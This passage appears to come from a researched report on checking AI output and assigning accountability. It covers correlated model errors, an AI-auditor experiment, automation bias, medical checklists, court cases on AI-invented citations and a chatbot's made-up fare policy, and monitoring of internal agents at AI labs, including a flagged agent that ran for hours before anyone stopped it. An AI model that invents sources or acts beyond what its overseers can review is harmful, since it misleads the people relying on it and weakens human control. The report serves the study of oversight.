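In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written programs fail independently, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of the calculated one.

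### Using a second AI model as the checker

A second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first, even if it comes from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is probably because certain wrong options are tempting, and they might tempt people too. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

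A majority vote among models can produce a wrong answer when many of them make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

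Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Each judge decided which of two answers was better. They combined five small models with two ways of asking the question to make ten judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206. Statistically, these ten were worth only

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

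independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. By the same formula, the three were worth 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point better than a single judge.

Adding weaker judges made the evidence more independent but did not make the vote more accurate. A panel of six strong judges and five weak ones counted as 3.8 independent judges, but it voted correctly only 91.5% of the time. A firm therefore needs a second checker that is competent and different from the first.

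Pooling the findings of several models can be more useful than a vote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. False alarms also accumulate when a firm pools findings, and a person might have to investigate many complaints to find the real errors. Litvak did not count false alarms.

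The exact amount of overlap is uncertain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six labs. The average correlation between their results fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional re-marking. If the marking scheme is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to share an error. The results were still correlated after the re-marking, and some of the shared failures were serious. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a hip X-ray on which seven medical AI systems all missed the same second fracture.

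People also make the same mistakes as each other, though perhaps less often than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Before relying on a second model, a firm can give both models the same sample of work with known errors and compare what they miss. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a possible way to choose candidates without that sample. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, adjusting for the characters each model used. Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were about half as common among the most different pairs of models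 as among the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no relationship with shared errors. The study covered 38 models but did not test whether pairs chosen this way make better checkers.

### Arslan's experiment with an AI auditor

Even a capable checker may repeat an earlier mistake after reading another's conclusion. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this in a simulated supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to delivery at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps and made a clean copy of each case for comparison. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted an earlier one or a missing record. GPT-4.1 mini ran all six agents in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in another, with 345,600 requests to each model.

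Arslan originally set out to study responsibility. In some runs the instructions made each agent individually responsible for reporting problems, and in others the agents shared the responsibility. Arslan preregistered the prediction that sharing responsibility would discourage agents from reporting problems, and that this effect would grow as the six steps were divided among more companies (one, three or six). The results did not support this for either model. The estimated change was 1.1 percentage points for GPT and −1.3 for Claude, both statistically compatible with zero.

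A later analysis of the same data did suggest that individual responsibility helped slightly, whatever the number of companies. It improved the agents' ability to tell defective cases from clean ones by about 4 percentage points for GPT and 6 for Claude, but GPT's improvement depended on the most emphatic of three wordings. This is weak support for naming one person as the checker, and it comes from AI agents, whose careers are not at risk as a person's would be.

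Arslan then asked a different model, Qwen3-30B, to act as an auditor and identify where each defect had entered. When GPT had played the agents, the auditor was right in 26.0% of cases if it read their reports and 63.9% if it read the original documents. When Claude had played the agents, the auditor did equally well with either source, because Claude's suggestions were more reliable.

Each report contained the agent's observations and could also name the step the agent suspected. In 59.5% of the GPT cases, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor was right in only 4.1% of these cases, while random guessing among the five possible steps would have been right in about 20%. Arslan deleted the line naming the suspected step, left the rest of each report unchanged, and ran the audit again.

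| Model playing the agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Auditor's accuracy with the agents' conclusion | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Removing the conclusion thus helped the auditor when the agents were wrong and hurt it when they were right. The deletion pays for itself if

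P(wrong) × gain when wrong > P(right) × loss when right.

With the GPT figures, that happens when the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The threshold for Claude is about 25%. The GPT agents were wrong far more often than their threshold, and the auditor's overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. The Claude agents failed to name the true origin in about 27% of cases, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

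A better auditor did not remove the problem. When the GPT agents had missed the true origin, deleting their conclusion raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. Arslan also repeated the experiment with a simulated software delivery process. The gains there were larger, at 48 and 61 percentage points, and accuracy did not clearly fall when the agents had been right, presumably because the remaining evidence was enough by itself.

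The auditor also repeated false alarms. In clean cases where an agent had wrongly reported a defect, it blamed an innocent company 34.4% of the time with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. It made no accusations in the 7,996 clean cases where every agent had stayed silent. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor makes almost no accusations of its own, but silence was the right answer in those cases, so they do not show what it would do if every agent had missed a real defect.

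Both settings were artificial, and Arslan devised the deletion test after the original plan was made. A repeat with both versions of the reports shuffled together gave nearly the same results, so a change in the auditing model between runs is unlikely to explain them. With the conclusion deleted, the auditor still reached only 45.2%, compared with 60.3% on the same kind of case with the original documents, so the reports had other weaknesses too.

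### What a handoff should carry

At a verification handoff, the checker needs the original evidence and should reach a finding before seeing the producer's verdict. In the example report, the analyst who recalculates a figure should not see the draft's figure until the recalculation is done. The lawyer has to see a quotation to check it, but doesn't need the analyst's note that it matches the ruling. Arslan similarly suggests that reports keep observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an organisation can hide the conclusions from the auditor.

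The firm can keep the producer's conclusion and let the checker open it after writing down a finding. If the checker and producer disagree, they can escalate the case. This might keep some of the value of a correct conclusion, although Arslan did not test it. The handoff rules described earlier ask for a copy of the cited page with the relevant passage marked. The mark saves time but also directs the checker's attention, so the checker should also read the surrounding text in case the next paragraph reverses the meaning.

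The handoff rules already require a record of what nobody checked. The record should also include how people checked the rest, so that a second lawyer can look for later rulings instead of comparing the quotations again. A cover marked only "checked" may reassure the second lawyer without showing what remains to be done.

Shared materials need recording too. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two supposedly independent ways of verifying its records. Both imported the same set of constants to interpret status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. Somebody found the errors only after rechecking the data because the results "felt thin". Two careful lawyers relying on the same faulty case database would have the same problem.

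### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available information contradicts it. Experience reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

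Training in AI may not stop people from accepting its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Every doctor could consult advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and did not involve real patients, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

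These results suggest that an AI system and a human who reviews its output are less independent than two separate checks. A radiologist who has not seen the system's suggestion may notice things it missed, but seeing the suggestion removes some of that advantage, as it did for Arslan's auditor. A firm could ask reviewers to make their own assessment first, but this takes longer and is impractical for a long report that the reviewer would have to write from scratch. It suits short judgments, such as whether a ruling supports a particular sentence.

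### Whether warnings make people check

Many organisations only warn users that AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to follow its diagnostic advice than those who saw no warning. In another study, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular false statement.

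People can also become more cautious without getting better at spotting errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities with an AI's help. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and having the AI imply its answer instead of stating it. All three reduced excessive reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

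Cues that made checking easier or pointed to likely errors did better. Source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. In a study of three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors. A warning in the example report that "the system sometimes cites rulings that a higher court has overturned" would therefore probably be more useful than a general disclaimer. The organisation can write such a warning only after studying the system's failures, so rule-based checking benefits from measurement here.

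This evidence covers people's final decisions better than how they reach them. Only six of the 18 studies examined whether people tried to verify an answer, and few took place in organisations that give customers or staff an AI adviser of their own. If a warning has no effect, the reader may have ignored it, or may have checked the answer and missed the error. An organisation would need to record which of these happened to know whether to change the warning or train the reader.

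### Handoffs, checklists and double-checks in medicine

Hospitals have studied handoffs and repeated checks for much longer than firms have used generative AI, and the results have varied widely. One of the successes is I-PASS, a structured way for doctors to hand over patients at shift changes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates the main points and asks questions.

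*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied I-PASS in the children's wards of nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The handoffs took no longer than before. The study compared the periods before and after the change, without a separate control group, so other improvements could explain part of the result. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and feedback with the new format, so the study cannot isolate the format's effect.

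*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) was the first large study of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and giving antibiotics on time, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. This study also compared periods before and after the change, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

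Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, since the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but they rule out anything close to the halving in the first study.

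Ontario's death rate was already lower, so there was less for a checklist to improve. The way hospitals introduced it probably also mattered. The eight hospitals in the first study had local teams who trained staff and followed the results, and even there, staff completed all six tracked safety steps in only 57% of operations. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in over 90% of operations, but nobody observed whether surgical teams stopped and went through it or just ticked the boxes. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many had probably not really used it.

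Double-checking drugs has the least convincing record, even though it seems the most direct safeguard. Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. When the rules required a double-check, nurses did one for more than 90% of doses, but those doses were no less likely to involve errors than doses checked by one nurse.

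Almost all of these were "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's result or worked alongside that nurse. Only about 1% were independent. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to, but the nurses may have done so when they had more time or had noticed something odd. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides little evidence about how well independent double-checks would work.

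A simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) shows why the kind of error also matters. They had emergency nurses prepare drugs either alone or with a second nurse checking. Pairs were much better than nurses working alone at noticing a wrong vial, which anyone can see by reading the label. Most pairs still missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, an error they could find only by recalculating the dose. In the earlier model's terms, θ was low for the vial and high for the dose.

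I-PASS gives the incoming doctor information they would otherwise lack, and having the doctor restate it can reveal a misunderstanding immediately. A checklist prompts people to do things they might forget, so it works only if they do them. A primed double-check adds a second signature but often no new information or method. Of the three, the primed double-check is most like a manager reading an AI-written report with the analyst's assurance attached and then signing it.

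A firm can test whether its second check catches what the first missed by planting a few known errors in drafts and recording who catches them. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the firm plants 20 false legal claims and two lawyers each miss five, it should expect only one or two to get past both if their misses are independent. If the same five get past both, the firm should change what the second lawyer does. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list and remove any that remain before the report goes to the client.

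## Who should answer when output outruns checking

When a false legal claim gets past two lawyers and reaches the client, someone has to explain how it happened and put it right. The main candidates are the person who signed the report, the manager in charge of the whole system or batch of work, the organisation that uses the AI, and the company that developed or sold it. Several can be accountable for the same error. For example, a lawyer may answer to a court while the firm answers to its client. But each controls different things, and punishing someone who could not have prevented the error does little to make the next report safer.

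### The person who signs

Courts have mostly held the signer responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and ChatGPT invented several rulings. A colleague signed the filing without reading any of them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the rulings, the two lawyers gave the court what they said was the text, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on both lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

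The best reason to hold the signer accountable is that the signer is the last person who can refuse to release the work. A lawyer who signs a filing can also find out in minutes whether a cited ruling exists, and the signature gives the court someone to question. It is less clear whether naming one person catches more errors, since sharing responsibility did no clear harm in Arslan's simulated supply chains.

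Sanctions have not stopped invented citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with them, which grew from about 500 cases in November 2025 to more than 1,000 by the following spring. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Incident counts like these don't give a failure rate, so the growth doesn't prove that sanctions are useless.

Some judges think fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One had used ChatGPT to add citations, and the others had put their names to the filings without checking. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had an AI policy and had investigated promptly.

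In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the leading English judgment, the High Court also considered the role of the signers' superiors. The court heard two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. In the other, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because questions remained about how others had trained and supervised the barrister. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against false citations, and warned that it would ask in future whether they had done so.

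### Moral crumple zones

The English court was wary of a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

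One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought it was shut and reduced the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

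The lawyer in the example report is closer to this position than the lawyers in *Mata*, who could have looked up the rulings and refused to file. This lawyer has one hour to check three legal claims that take 40 minutes each. Suppose the manager has promised the client the report that evening and the lawyer signs. If one of the claims is false, the client will have the lawyer's name, although the manager set the deadline that made the error likely. The lawyer still deserves some blame for signing instead of saying that nobody had checked two of the claims, but a junior employee may not feel able to refuse.

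A person serves as a crumple zone when they are blamed for an error they had little power to prevent. To judge whether holding someone accountable is fair, one can ask whether they had the time, access and skill to catch the error, and whether they could have stopped the release.

### Authority and checking capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, turn these conditions into an argument about volume. They consider software teams in which AI agents write code changes, automated tests run on each change, and a person approves it. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. A person has capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision does, why, and how it could go wrong. A decision D falls into a "responsibility vacuum" if D has happened and no person or body E had both. In symbols,

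Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)).

Let G be the number of decisions that need approval each week, and H the approver's checking capacity, the number that this person can properly check in a week. The argument then runs as follows:

1. While G is no larger than H, the approver can understand each decision and fairly answer for it.
2. An organisation can raise G by running more agents, but H grows at best in proportion to its staff.
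3. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, which they call τ, the time for each decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it. The approver starts to rely on substitutes, such as a message that all tests have passed.
4. The organisation still requires a person to approve each decision, and nobody owns the batch as a whole. The approver therefore keeps the authority without the capacity, and nobody has both.

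The organisation's records don't show this change, because an approval looks the same whether the approver studied the code or glanced at the test results. Romanchuk and Bondar also think extra automated tests make the problem worse, because a busy approver will look at whatever is quickest to read, and more test results mean less time spent on the code itself. Eventually the approver no longer knows the code well enough to understand it.

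The consulting firm, for example, produces 20 reports a month containing 60 legal claims in total, which take a lawyer 40 hours to check. If AI lets the firm produce 60 reports a month, the 180 claims would take 120 hours to check. A lawyer who still has 40 hours must either cut the time spent on each claim from 40 minutes to about 13 or leave two thirds of the claims unread. In either case, the lawyer's approval of all 180 would be weak evidence that they are correct.

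Romanchuk and Bondar's model is conceptual, and they offer no data for it. They don't estimate τ, arguing that they only need it to exist, so a manager can't use the model to tell whether a team has passed τ. They also assume the sudden loss of meaning in the third step. A lawyer with a third of the time needed could check a third of the claims properly and sign only for those, so the vacuum appears when the organisation insists on a signature for everything.

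They are also too pessimistic about some automated checks. Ordinary software tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so passing them is poor evidence that a change is safe. But an approver who has run Freivalds' test 20 times can vouch for a matrix product without following the multiplication. H can be very large for outputs that come with a check like this, though few reports or business decisions have one.

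Romanchuk and Bondar see three options when AI produces more than people can check, though they limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. An organisation can restrict output to what people can review, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. The first option keeps the person who signs off accountable, and the others move accountability to the manager or the organisation.

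### How much people review at AI companies

AI developers are a good place to look for this gap because their own agents do so much of their work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Another copy of Claude reads each proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code.

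OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team at the company that has already made human review of code changes optional. AI agents review one another's code and revise it until every agent reviewer approves.

People see an even smaller share of what the agents do while working. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, when the company had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 that month. A second monitor reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

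*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of all activity this represents. Anthropic has said that the second monitor flags one or two records in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore examine between one in a million and one in two million records. OpenAI's disclosures imply a share of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for its internal coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that wants governments to require more disclosure.

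These figures cover dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who look over their own agents' work, so they understate how much people see. A record of an agent's activity also differs from an output that someone uses. Reviewing a tiny share would be reasonable if the monitors reliably chose the right 50 cases, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers do, and Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate that step extensively. Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that, at 50 cases a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency.

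Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code changes at 224 organisations with AI projects, and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. The share of changes reviewed stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% at the start of 2024, before the paper could detect any AI-written changes, so AI explains at most part of this group's low share.

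### The company that doubled its code changes

The best evidence on what happens next comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged code changes per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase was due to AI. The paper's main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

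The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Romanchuk and Bondar would predict much the same pattern, a steady amount of real checking and a growing number of approvals. A reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't show how many approvals had become a formality. Total human review also increased. On these figures, the number of changes with a written comment rose by about two thirds,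 while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change after it has caused trouble, fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues warn that the share of reverts can look low because the number of changes is growing quickly. The company was also keen on AI and had paid for unlimited use, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound.

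The study therefore weakens the view that less human review soon leads to bad code, at least where developers can undo mistakes. But it is not evidence against Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, which is about whether anyone can account for a change. If one of the unreviewed changes had deleted a customer's records, the low revert rate would not have helped the company explain why it released that change.

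### The manager who owns the system or batch

A reviewer at that company could not have given a good explanation either. The chief technology officer set the target and counted merged changes, and reviewers had to review whatever arrived. A reviewer could explain a single approval, but it was the officer who could explain why the number of reviewers had not kept up, or why the target ignored how carefully people reviewed.

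The best argument for holding a manager accountable is that the manager controls both G and H. A manager can slow the work down, hire checkers, change the AI system or stop using it. If a manager answers for a whole batch of 1,000 outputs and has accepted a failure rate of 1%, we should expect about ten failures, so finding one doesn't prove carelessness. The manager should instead have to show why 1% was acceptable, how many outputs people sampled, and what happened after each failure. Batch ownership therefore suits rate-based checking. An owner who has no estimate of the rate can still be asked who checked what, and how many planted errors the checkers caught.

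The owner must also be able to stop the system quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone ended it.

Managers tend to own components, so no one may be responsible for errors that arise between them. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, recommends naming an owner for each boundary where one team's uncertain output becomes another team's input. Iyer's example is Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme at issue in *Amato*. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging, and an automated process then treated the estimates as actual income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt involved no AI model, but the same failure could easily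 occur if an AI system's guesses were passed on as facts without being verified. Iyer's evidence that such boundaries are the weakest point comes from scoring invented scenarios, not from observing teams.

Managers can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If a board demands twice the output and refuses to pay for more checkers, a middle manager who is accountable for the batch has little more control than the reviewers.

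### The organisation that uses the AI

Outsiders usually can't tell who inside an organisation made a decision, and they shouldn't have to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot's reply described a nonexistent policy that let customers claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Iyer classifies the case as a dispute over who owns an AI agent's actions.

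The organisation chose to use the AI, benefits from it, and can spread the cost of failures over all its customers. It can also decide which manager or employee should answer internally, which a customer cannot do. Making the organisation accountable gives it a reason to make that decision before something goes wrong.

The weakness is that an organisation can compensate the public without learning why the failure happened or explaining it to them. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that their third option leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions, because still nobody has both made the decision and understood it.

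The EU's AI Act requires organisations to deal with part of this problem. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, lending and access to public benefits, Article 26 obliges the organisation using the AI (the "deployer") to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it seems to present a serious risk
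- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them

Under Article 14, the provider has a matching duty to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

Article 26 comes close to Romanchuk and Bondar's requirement because overseers must have both competence and authority. But the Act sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. An employer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and then send that person 1,000 job applications a day. A regulator might decide that this overseer lacks the "necessary support", though this is not explicit in the text.

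These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most consulting reports and ordinary software changes fall outside the high-risk category, so the duties will not apply to them.

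### The developer or vendor

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) proposed holding responsible the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. With AI outputs, that is the party best able to measure and prevent failures.

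Sometimes the vendor is clearly the one who should answer. Suppose that 1,000 firms each publish 800 references a month and pay $2 per reference to confirm that the cited work exists. Together they spend $1.6 million a month. If the vendor could build the same lookup into its system for one cent a reference, the checks would cost $8,000 a month. A vendor that had to pay for false references would have a strong reason to do this, but one that bears none of the loss may leave the checking to its customers. The vendor also decides when to update the model, and each update makes every customer's measured failure rate out of date.

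For other failures, the user can prevent them more easily than the vendor can. The vendor doesn't know the client's circumstances or what the client will do with a legal claim, and it rarely learns whether the advice turned out well. If it had to pay for every bad decision that followed from an output, it might refuse to sell to law firms or raise its price for everyone. Users might also check less if they knew somebody else would pay.

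Vendors' contracts leave most of the loss with users. The terms OpenAI published for individual users in December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Business contracts commonly cap liability at about a year's fees.

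A new EU directive on product liability will override such caps for some harms. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A developer will be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for harms such as injury, damage to personal property and lost data, so a business that loses money after acting on a false legal claim can't recover the loss under the directive.

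### Insurance and the remaining loss

Organisations normally insure against losses they can't pass on, but some US insurers are withdrawing cover for losses from generative AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many of them use, has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add it.

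General liability policies seldom cover bad professional advice, so these exclusions matter more to a shop whose chatbot defames somebody than to a consulting firm. The firm relies on professional liability insurance, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for those policies that bars claims arising from any use of AI. A firm therefore has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

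Suppose a client loses $500,000 by acting on a false legal claim in a consulting firm's report. The firm's contract caps its liability at $100,000. If the firm could prove that its AI vendor was at fault, it would recover at most the $6,000 it paid the vendor over the past year. If the firm's insurer had excluded AI, the firm would lose at least $94,000 and the client $400,000. If the client is a government department, people on income support may lose money too, and they have no contract with any of these parties.

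Some insurers will cover AI failures if they can measure performance first. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for certain legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than Armilla expected from its initial assessment. A firm that has measured its failure rate may therefore find it easier to insure the remaining losses.

### Matching the answer to the work

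The signer should answer for work that one person can check properly and can refuse to release. Court filings fit this description, as did the *Amato* summary in the Deloitte report. The three legal claims in the example report also fit if the lawyer has two hours to check them. A signer who has too little time should be able to say so in writing, and accountability for any release should then pass to whoever overrules them.

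AI produces too many code changes, references and routine customer answers for a signature on each one to mean much. A manager should instead answer for the whole batch, as long as the manager can limit the volume, pay for checkers and stop the system. This works best where people can undo mistakes, as developers could at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The organisation should answer to customers and other outsiders for both kinds of work. Its internal arrangements may explain a failure, but they don't justify sending an injured customer to a junior employee or a software company. The vendor should bear the cost of failures that it can prevent for everyone at once, or that it causes by changing a model without notice. Individual users have little power to obtain this by contract, though a large customer can at least bargain for advance notice of updates and a higher cap on the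 vendor's liability.

Some work, such as large payments that an AI agent makes without approval, happens too fast for people to check and can cause irreversible damage. No choice of signer or manager can make up for the missing checks, and compensation may come too late for a customer who has gone bankrupt. The organisation should limit such work to the volume that people can check, or to transactions that an ordinary program can block, and accept the loss of speed.

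## Objections to governing by checking rules

Limiting AI work to what people can check delays some useful work and prevents some from being done. Critics doubt that fixed checking rules are worth the delay and the lost work, and some also doubt that the rules avoid guesswork.

### Hidden estimates

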